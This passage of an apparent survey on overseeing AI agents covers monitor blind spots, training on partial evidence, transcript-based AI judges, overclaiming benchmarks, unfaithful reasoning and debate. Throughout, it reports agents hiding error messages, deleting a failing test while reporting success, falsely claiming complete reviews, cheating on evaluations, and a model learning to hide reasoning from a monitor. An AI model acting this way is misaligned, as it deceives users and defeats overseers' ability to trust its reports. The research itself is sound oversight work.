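A fourth experiment, on simple equations, shows the difference between information that is missing from the reasoning and information that is there but that the monitor can't interpret. The monitor had to predict from the reasoning whether the model would get the right answer, and the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers that the monitor predicted would be wrong. A small model learned to leave steps out. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens (word fragments) to about 100, the estimated mutual information fell, and the monitor rejected almost everything, although the model still solved nearly 60% of the equations. In one run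 that also rewarded mutual information, the estimate rose to the highest of all, but the monitor still rejected most of the reasoning. The text was informative about the model's answers when measured by the model itself, but the monitor couldn't interpret it. The model also got very few equations right in that run, so the result illustrates the distinction but doesn't demonstrate a practical skill.

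The theory covers properties of the model's output, so it may not apply to questions about the model itself, such as whether it realises that it is being tested. Mutual information also counts information even when nobody could feasibly extract it, so a high value doesn't guarantee that any available judge will do well.

### Training on how a run looks

A blind spot does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training changes the agent in response to the verdicts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in which the people comparing an agent's runs have only partial evidence of them. The paper calls the true value of a run G. An evaluator who has only a log must average G over the runs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one seems. This average, G_obs, is the run's value as it looks to the evaluator. If the training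 software treats the evaluator's choices as though they rested on full information, it favours the agent with the highest average G_obs.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Completing both earns 11 points, stopping after the drivers earns 1, and attempting CUDA and failing earns −4. The agent can also hide error messages during the CUDA installation. A failure then scores below −4, because the user would want to know about it, but the log is identical to that of an agent that stopped after the drivers.

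Suppose hiding the failure lowers the run's true value by another five points, to −9, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The evaluator then values the run at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. It values a failure with its error message in the log at its true value, −4. Since a success is worth 11 either way, training favours the agent that switches the messages off. With these numbers, the evaluator would have to think the chance of a concealed failure was above 50% before training favoured ordinary logging.

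Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the trained agent gets a higher apparent score than the truly best agent would, and the evaluator overestimates its performance by more. The definition refers to the evaluator's estimates and does not require the agent to intend anything. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true value so that the evaluator underestimates its performance less. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

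The paper proves that at least one of the two must occur whenever training selects an agent that is not truly optimal, provided that the same state always produces the same observation. For any run, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G. The selected agent looks at least as good as the best agent but is worse, so its average G_obs − G is larger. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the selected agent more than the best agent, or underestimate it less.

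Another example shows that adjusting the evaluator's level of trust may not be enough. An agent installs Python and, optionally, the NumPy package. The default log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but annoys the user. Suppose the best course is to attempt the installation with the default log. If the evaluator tends to assume that a log without errors means NumPy was installed, training favours skipping NumPy, because that avoids the risk of a logged error. If the evaluator is more doubtful, training favours the long log. No level of trust in between makes training clearly favour the best course.

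The paper also gives a simple example in which no pattern of evaluator preferences would lead training to pick the best of three actions. The best action usually leads to a state that looks the same as the result of the second, worse action, but occasionally leads to the result of the third, which looks different. If the evaluator prefers the shared appearance, training picks the second action because it produces that appearance reliably, and if the evaluator prefers the other appearance, training picks the third.

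### What better modelling of the evaluator can recover

Part of the trouble is that the training software treats the evaluator's feedback as if the evaluator knew everything that happened. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what the software could learn if it had an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons. They find that it could recover the true values up to a harmless constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*, which consists of changes to the rewards that leave the evaluator's expected value for every log the same. The evaluator would give the same feedback before and after such a change, so no amount of feedback can determine which rewards are right.

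In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero. Comparisons between other runs show how much the evaluator values stopping after Python. The software can combine this with the weights the evaluator gives to the two explanations of a silent log, and solve for the value of a silent installation. A judge's inability to detect failures in individual runs therefore does not always prevent training from working.

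In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so feedback can determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that places an extremely high value on succeeding with messages off can therefore fit the feedback perfectly, and an agent trained on it would hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tried both approaches in four versions of these examples, with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best course. Training with the correct description of the evaluator found it in three versions, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. They don't solve the harder problem of getting such a description for an actual person, but they prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the description cause only small mistakes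 in the inferred values.

### Why no channel has to be best

An overseer might hope to rely on the most informative channel alone. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source of information as more informative than another if, whatever the decision, any expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first.

Source B is a *garbling* of source A if someone who has A could imitate B by discarding or scrambling information, without knowing the truth. QuantEcon's lecture notes, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, give an example. A signal has three values, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in one state of the world and 10%, 30% and 60% in the other. Replacing the middle value with a coin toss between the outer two leaves a signal that is right 75% of the time. The original signal can't be recreated from this one, because the coin toss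 hides which outer values were originally middle ones.

Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In 1951 he had fully proved this only for questions with two possible answers. He gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

Some kinds of oversight evidence can be ranked this way. The final message is a garbling of the full transcript, because anyone with the transcript can delete the rest. In the original 100 bookings, the message is also a garbling of the database on the question of whether a booking exists. Someone with only the database could imitate the messages by writing "booked" for every reservation and, when there is none, tossing a coin to decide whether to write it. For any decision that depends only on whether the booking exists, the database is therefore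 at least as good as the message.

The ranking no longer holds once the overseer has a second question. Suppose half of the runs end with a reservation and, independently, the agent reads the traveller's medical files in half of the runs. Suppose also that every transcript contains the airline's confirmation, because the airline dropped the missing reservations only after confirming them. A judge who sees only the database is always right about the reservation and right half the time about the files, while a judge who sees only the transcript is always right about the files and right half the time about the reservation. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes that, in general, if one goal strictly favours the first source and another strictly favours the second, neither source can be a garbling of the other.

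Even for a single yes-or-no question, which of two sources is better can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the airline's error log has an entry for every failed booking and for a quarter of the successful ones. Judging the 100 runs by that log means rejecting 20 good bookings and missing no failures, while judging them by the final messages means missing ten failures and rejecting no good bookings. If both mistakes are equally bad, the messages are better, with ten mistakes against 20. If a missed failure is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, the log is better, because the ten missed failures are as bad as 50 wrong rejections and the log makes only 20.

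According to *Weighted Garbling* (2024), which proposes a more permissive ranking, Blackwell's ranking is "quite demanding" and leaves many sources of evidence impossible to compare. However, having two pieces of evidence is always at least as informative as having only one of them, as the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out. This assumes a judge who uses all the evidence perfectly and without effort, which may not be true of people and AI models reading a long transcript.

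### Base rates, further questions and near-identical evidence

A judge who has checked earlier bookings may know that one announcement in nine is false. That knowledge lets the judge correct the estimated success rate from 90% to 80%, and it may justify a database check. But it applies equally to all 90 announcements, so it doesn't help the judge pick out the ten false ones.

Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of this objection. If the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment, the average apparent value of the agent's runs equals their average true value. The evaluator could even give correct feedback about an agent without observing anything it did. The paper describes this case as unrealistic. The evaluator would have to learn how often the agent fails from other evidence, and the agent keeps changing during training, so a failure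 rate measured earlier may no longer be accurate.

Background knowledge can help a judge tell runs apart if it differs from run to run. For example, a judge who hears that the airline's system was down on Tuesday can treat Tuesday's announcements with more suspicion. But that judge is then using evidence about the world as well as the final message.

A judge may also be able to ask for more evidence. The definition still applies if the evidence includes every answer the judge could obtain. A blind spot is then a failure that would produce the same answers as a success to every question the judge could ask. Asking the airline can expose a dropped booking, but asking the agent can't if all it ever received was a confirmation. Questioning the agent could help if it has the relevant information, but Lang and colleagues note that getting a model to reveal what it knows is itself an unsolved problem.

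When evidence is noisy, a type of failure is a blind spot if it is as likely as success to produce each possible piece of evidence. Comparing probabilities instead of individual records answers the strongest objection to the definition, which is that real evidence is almost never exactly identical. Two transcripts of similar runs differ in their timestamps, wording and order of steps, but most such differences have nothing to do with success. A judge can't use a difference that is equally common after successes and failures.

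Some evidence differs only faintly between success and failure, and the square-root bound limits how much a judge can gain from it. If the evidence carries 0.005 nats of information about success, no judge can use it to gain more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Such evidence can still be useful across many cases. If false announcements of success tend to be slightly shorter than true ones, an overseer with thousands of messages could notice that false ones had become more common, or choose which bookings to check first, without being able to tell whether any particular traveller has a seat.

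## Reading the transcript: reward models and AI judges

A transcript preserves the reasons an agent gave for its choices, the order in which it acted and the doubts it wrote down. The finished product and the state of the world usually preserve none of these. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, describes a real coding session in which a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had removed one test, which was failing. Its report to the user listed the integration tests as converted, with a tick. Someone comparing the old and new code could find that a test was gone, but only the reasoning shows that the agent knew it had been failing.

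The order of actions matters when an answer has to come from the right evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes software that scores an agent's answer separately from the recorded path to it. One sample question is whether an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that reads a report dated 12 March may give the expected answer, but from information Morgan didn't have. In one of Flynt's case studies, two AI judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. GroundEval checked the record and scored the run 0. Nobody could have detected the missing retrieval from the answer alone, because an agent that had read the document could have written the same words.

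Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail on a benchmark can hide a shortcut, or a dangerous action on the way to a good result. NIST has used transcript review to find agents that cheated on evaluations, for example by reading a later version of a software project that already contained the fix. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but NIST warns that its review tool may have missed others.

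*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives a more general reason to value transcripts. If a person can read one and tell whether the behaviour in it is acceptable, the developer has ground truth, a verdict reliable enough to measure other things against. The developer can then change the training and read new transcripts to see whether the problem has gone. Hubinger, who wrote the essay for colleagues at Anthropic, thought people could still oversee the models of late 2025 this way. They sometimes needed AI help, but only because the transcripts were long.

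He expects this to stop working for systems smarter than their overseers, because such systems may do things too complex for a person to understand. The transcript would then contain the evidence, but no human reader could extract it.

### What a transcript can leave out

Hubinger's argument concerns problems that a good enough reader could find in the transcript. Other failures leave no trace there. For example, when the airline dropped the booking after confirming it, the agent's report was false but worded exactly like a true one.

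An action may also be missing from the record. Some coding tools store the work of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) in separate files. A judge that receives only the main agent's file can't tell whether a subagent read a document. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to gather these files to measure what their agents had read.

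A transcript doesn't contain facts that nobody looked up. Suppose an agent searches one of two folders and reports that no review of an incident exists. The transcript is the same whether or not the second folder contains a review. But it shows that the agent never opened the second folder, so a judge can reject the report as unsupported without knowing whether it is false.

The transcript also doesn't contain reasons that the agent never wrote down. Two agents might recommend the same hotel in the same words, one because it is good value and the other because it read in the prompt that the user's boss likes the hotel.

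Restricting what counts as evidence can solve part of this problem. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that operate screens, an AI judge first lists what the screenshots show, without deciding whether the task succeeded. The agent's thoughts count as evidence only if the same information is visible on the screen. This keeps the judge from accepting the agent's claims without visible support, but it can't reveal what was on a page the agent never opened.

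### Final reports checked against logs

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes AI systems that, in its author's experience, oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Later studies tried to measure how often this happens.

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, which gives agents file-review jobs such as auditing billing software for security faults or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files fit within the model's context window, so the agent could review them all. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the list of touched files.

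Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. They explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers also planted defects in the files and counted how many each report missed.

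| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most, but their users knew the review was incomplete, unlike users who were falsely told it was complete.

In an agent's final message, a false claim of a complete review can look just like a true one. With the log, a program that only counts lines can find the untouched files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence had fully appeared in their tool results, compared with 1.8% of the others. But when the evidence had fully appeared and the agent still didn't report the defect, tool results can't show whether the model overlooked it or noticed it and left it out.

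When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents more often touched every file, but their reports were still unreliable. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, 83% to 100% of each model's reports failed to disclose the gap.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing a Claude Opus model, which may have biased the results against that model.

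Rates in ordinary use look much lower, though the Transluce study counted something narrower. It applied an AI judge with a detailed rubric to 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. "Severe" meant the behaviour either was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. The team also designed the rubric to avoid wrongly labelling sessions as severe.

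Transluce defined overselling as presenting work as more complete or better checked than the transcript suggests. A session doesn't count as overselling if a tool wrongly reported success and the agent passed that on, so the 1.8% figure is not an estimate of how often users received false reports.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) starts from SWE-chat sessions in which the agent later admitted that a report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common fault. Dealing with a false report took users 4.3 further messages on average, and almost 13 minutes of recorded time. Something exposed the error in each of these cases, so they can't show the effects of errors that went unnoticed.

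### How well AI judges detect false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied how often agents report success when the task actually failed, and whether AI judges can detect this from transcripts. The main data were 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service test, by eight model families. Based on the final state of the database, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

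A program identified the false successes by searching the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that claimed success, such as "successfully" or "all set". Phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" marked an honest failure, and messages with both kinds or neither were ambiguous. The program found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human judgement agreed with it on 91.5% of the 200 labels checked.

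False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain and it also differs from the others in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Before its false claims, the Qwen model wrote long reasoning about why the action should have worked, but didn't check whether it had.

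The second data set came from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't need to interpret their wording. Advani excluded the two agent designs, out of four, that never recorded a failure, as well as runs that recorded nothing. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of them the agent had recorded a success.

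To test the judges, Advani had each one give every run a suspicion score and summarised the scores with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one false success and one true success at random. Then

AUROC = P(the false success has the higher score) + ½ · P(the scores are equal)

A judge that always ranks a false success as more suspicious than a true one has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are or on how suspicious a run must look before someone investigates. If each possible transcript were as common among false successes as among true ones, every judge would have an AUROC of 0.5. So if even one judge reliably does better, the transcripts must contain some information about which successes are real.

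Advani tried five AI judges on about 300 τ²-bench runs, with five sets of instructions. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't receive the agent's last message. Giving the judges the task's full specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with it. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54.

Simple text classifiers did much better. These programs count words and word pairs and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks outside their training data, they scored 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld.

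Much of the judges' poor performance on τ²-bench was probably judge error and not a blind spot. One reason to think so doesn't depend on the classifiers. As with the simulated shopping carts, a complete transcript determines the final state if only recorded actions can change it. A judge that also has the specification can check that state against it, so a perfect judge would make no mistakes. This argument requires complete transcripts, however. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when preparing runs for the classifiers, and a cut like that could remove a detail the judge needs.

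The classifiers' scores need more caution. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes on τ²-bench but only 15 of the 616 false ones, so simply flagging every conversation that wasn't about telecom would give an AUROC of about 0.71. Classifiers that Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, reached only 0.66 to 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one of them reached 0.83, although those examples may have come from the same tasks as the test runs.

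The classifiers could also have relied on the phrases used to define the labels, since every false success contained a phrase from Advani's list but true successes didn't have to. When Advani left out the last message to check for this, the AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, though training and test runs could share tasks in that test.

Every run in the AppWorld comparison had failed, so the figures don't measure how well the judges or the classifier detected failure. In half the runs the agent falsely claimed success, and in the other half it recorded the failure honestly. A perfect judge of completion would mark every run as failed and have an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.54 isn't evidence of a bad judge. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it could predict whether an agent that had failed would admit it, not that it could recognise failure. The judges also received only the names of the agents' actions,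 without the results.

Advani reports that if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier would find 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, against roughly 45% of the judge's. Reviewing 10% of the judge's runs could find at most about 22% of the false successes, even if every flagged run were one, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the classifier's advantage.

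All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better. The study gives good evidence that these judges failed to use information in the transcripts, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much information the transcripts contained.

### A jury with the reference answer

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested somewhat newer judges on a harder question. They distinguish four tiers of access to a model's reasoning:

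- the internal activity of the network
- the raw reasoning that the model writes before its answer
- a processed version, such as a summary from the company that runs the model
- the explanation that the user receives

The last three tiers are versions of the transcript. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may omit hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a judge needs to assess how confident the model was. An outside evaluator who receives only summaries may therefore never see doubts that the developer could have read.

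In the main experiment, three AI models analysed pieces of code for security faults. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the analyst's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 analyses incorrect across the three analysts, and the jury recognised four of them.

For one of the analysts, DeepSeek-14B, the jury gave the right label 42% of the time, whereas labelling everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. When the researchers required quoted code as evidence for each claim, the jury made the opposite error and accepted almost nothing as correct.

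One of the jury's errors concerned a program that copies a piece of text twice into a reserved block of memory. According to the analysis, a hidden null character, which marks the end of a text, would make the program underestimate the text's length and then overflow the block. The jury had the code, which was enough on its own to refute this claim, because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. If the measured length is n, two copies and an end marker need 2n + 1 bytes, which is exactly what the program reserves.

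The jury had so much evidence that its failures are hard to attribute to missing information. An independent expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), while the jury's kappa was about 0.15. The experts disagreed with each other, so some of the labels may be wrong, but that doesn't explain the difference between the expert and the jury. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better judges. They add that once a judge may be better than people, agreement with human labels can't establish that it is reliable, and someone would have to check its verdicts another way, such as by running the reported attack.

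### Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation

A jury can assess whether reasoning is sound without knowing whether the model reasoned that way. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning may still contain a valid argument, but it is poor evidence of why the model acted as it did.

The usual test is to add a hint to the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research and reports that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. Other studies in the review found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), how much an answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the problem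 and the model's training, not simply with the model's size. Large models without special training in reasoning often give answers that don't depend on what they write. The transcript should therefore reveal more about how a model solved a hard problem than about how it solved an easy one.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) examines cases in which a model should represent a source faithfully but changes its content. Claude Sonnet usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without ever mentioning the change. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, with 81% of its reasoning classified as faithful.

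In the Claude case, the reason for the change appears in the model's reasoning, so a judge who also has the original instruction can recognise that the model departed from it. GPT-4o made its changes without mentioning them. A judge could still find them by comparing the output with the source, but could not learn why the model made them.

A single transcript can't show the influence of a hint that the model never mentions. Researchers detect it by asking the same question with and without the hint and comparing the answers. Li and colleagues did this with 398 multiple-choice questions, adding a false statement that an expert favoured a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option in 112 cases. It had answered the plain question correctly in only 48 of them, so the hint may not have caused the other 64 errors.

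An AI monitor then judged a balanced set of 22 cases and correctly identified every case in which the hint had changed the answer. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and every changed case in this set ended with the hinted option, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well. The model's reasoning mentioned the expert in about 73% of a selected set of cases. That doesn't establish that the hint worked in the way the model described, and seven attempts to locate its effect inside the network found no compact mechanism.

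How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. It barely hinders an overseer who is checking whether an agent called the booking tool, since other software recorded the call, but it seriously hinders one who is trying to find out whether the agent chose an airline for the traveller's benefit.

### Reward models trained on what people could read

A reward model inherits the limits of the evidence behind its training labels as well as the evidence it reads itself. In the earlier example of 100 bookings, 80 of the agent's 90 announcements of success are true, and a reward model that reads only the final message must give all 90 the same score. Suppose people value a real booking at 1, an admitted failure at 0 and a false success at −c, and know how often announcements are false. The average value of an announcement is then

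(80 × 1 − 10 × c) / 90

This is above zero unless c is greater than 8. After a failed booking, the agent therefore gets more reward for announcing success than for admitting failure, unless people think a false success is more than eight times as bad as a booking is good. Giving the reward model the full log would let it score true and false announcements of success differently. But if the people who compared the runs had read only the messages, their choices would not train it to do so.

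*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect on human judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on a reward model's scores. People checking the model's answers to questions made errors 42.9% of the time before this training and 58.5% after it. When they checked programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

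Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code behind these results, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found major bugs that they think may explain much of the effect. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The programming experiment had based its reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using a reward model trained on human preferences. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that these experiments don't demonstrate it. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but disagrees with that defence.

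More recent evidence comes from models in commercial use. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. OverclaimBench has no results for the same models without that training, so this doesn't show that the training had no effect.

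Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming but tested neither. The first is that graders couldn't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, so training rewarded the report. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so their reports never differed from their work. A grader with access to the full log would help in the first case. In the second, it would help only once training included tasks long or tedious enough for a model to leave part of the work undone.

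## Debate and process supervision: judging arguments and steps

A judge who can only read text may do better if the text has a useful structure. Debate structures it as an argument between two AI systems, and process supervision structures it as steps that the judge can assess one at a time. Both replace a question that is too hard for the judge with smaller ones. How much this helps depends on whether the judge can answer the smallest questions from the text alone.

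### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two systems argue for their answers in a limited number of short turns, and a person picks the winner. The two systems can be copies of one model, and training adjusts that model towards whatever wins. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The rules differ from those of a school debating contest in two ways. Nobody assigns the sides, so the systems may give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting a single claim, even if the opponent's other claims stand. This keeps debates short, because the debaters follow one line of argument instead of covering every consideration.

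Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this. Models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs, although their arguments for the opposite position were sometimes more elaborate and better.

Irving and colleagues also offer a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only fast calculations, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What this program can decide depends on the help it gets:

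- With no help, it can answer the questions in the class P, which are easy to solve.
- If one AI system supplies an answer and supporting evidence, it can handle the class NP, in which a correct "yes" is easy to check.
- If two opposed systems take turns, it can decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes perfect play in a game like Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP, though nobody has proved it. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

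### From a long dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes between 1 and 64, when there are 18. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
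|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. The judge did six small sums and checked one number instead of 64. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had started with the correct count, she could have split it correctly every time, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge.

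The judge can settle this dispute by arithmetic alone, but disputes about facts can require a check outside the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a software project. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the code for that input, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the change, but someone has to check which version is installed.

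A debate about whether an agent booked a flight would come down to whether the airline's database holds a reservation. More argument can't settle that, so the judge has to query the database or rely on a record that the debaters could not have written. For questions like these, debate can reduce the number of observations a judge needs, perhaps to one, but it can't eliminate them.

A judge can sometimes trust a claim because an opponent could have exposed it as false and didn't. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it showed to a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If one lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal that pixel and win, so leaving it hidden amounted to admitting that the claim was true. The honest side usually won in informal play, but Irving and colleagues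 reported no formal results.

### Experiments with a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could show the judge short excerpts, which the software highlighted to certify that they were word for word. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

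The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with AI models as the experts and both people and AI models as judges. In both studies the judge chose between two answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

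| Study | Experts | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues removed the certified quotations and left only arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges given only the quotations were more accurate than those given both. The researchers acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

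Certification establishes that the words are in the story, but the debater still chooses which words to show. An opponent who has read the same story can supply what the first debater left out. Consultancy has no such opponent. Failure to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of the judges' errors in the study by Michael and colleagues and 74% in the one by Khan and colleagues. Khan and colleagues also found that selecting for more persuasive experts made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

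### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In those experiments, debate could help by giving the judge missing evidence. When the judge has everything needed to settle the question, any gain has to come from reducing the judge's errors or making the information easier to extract.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges a programming problem or a visual puzzle together with a stronger model's solution. In consultancy, the model defended its solution unopposed. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and argued its case. Debate raised the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models tested. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

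The other two pairs gained nothing. In those pairs the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs.

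*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When the judge read the solution alone, its approval rose during training while the model's accuracy eventually fell. When the judge also read a critique, its verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. For comparison, training directly on the correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%.

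The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate, so the verdicts no longer distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the limit can also keep a critic from explaining a difficult point properly.

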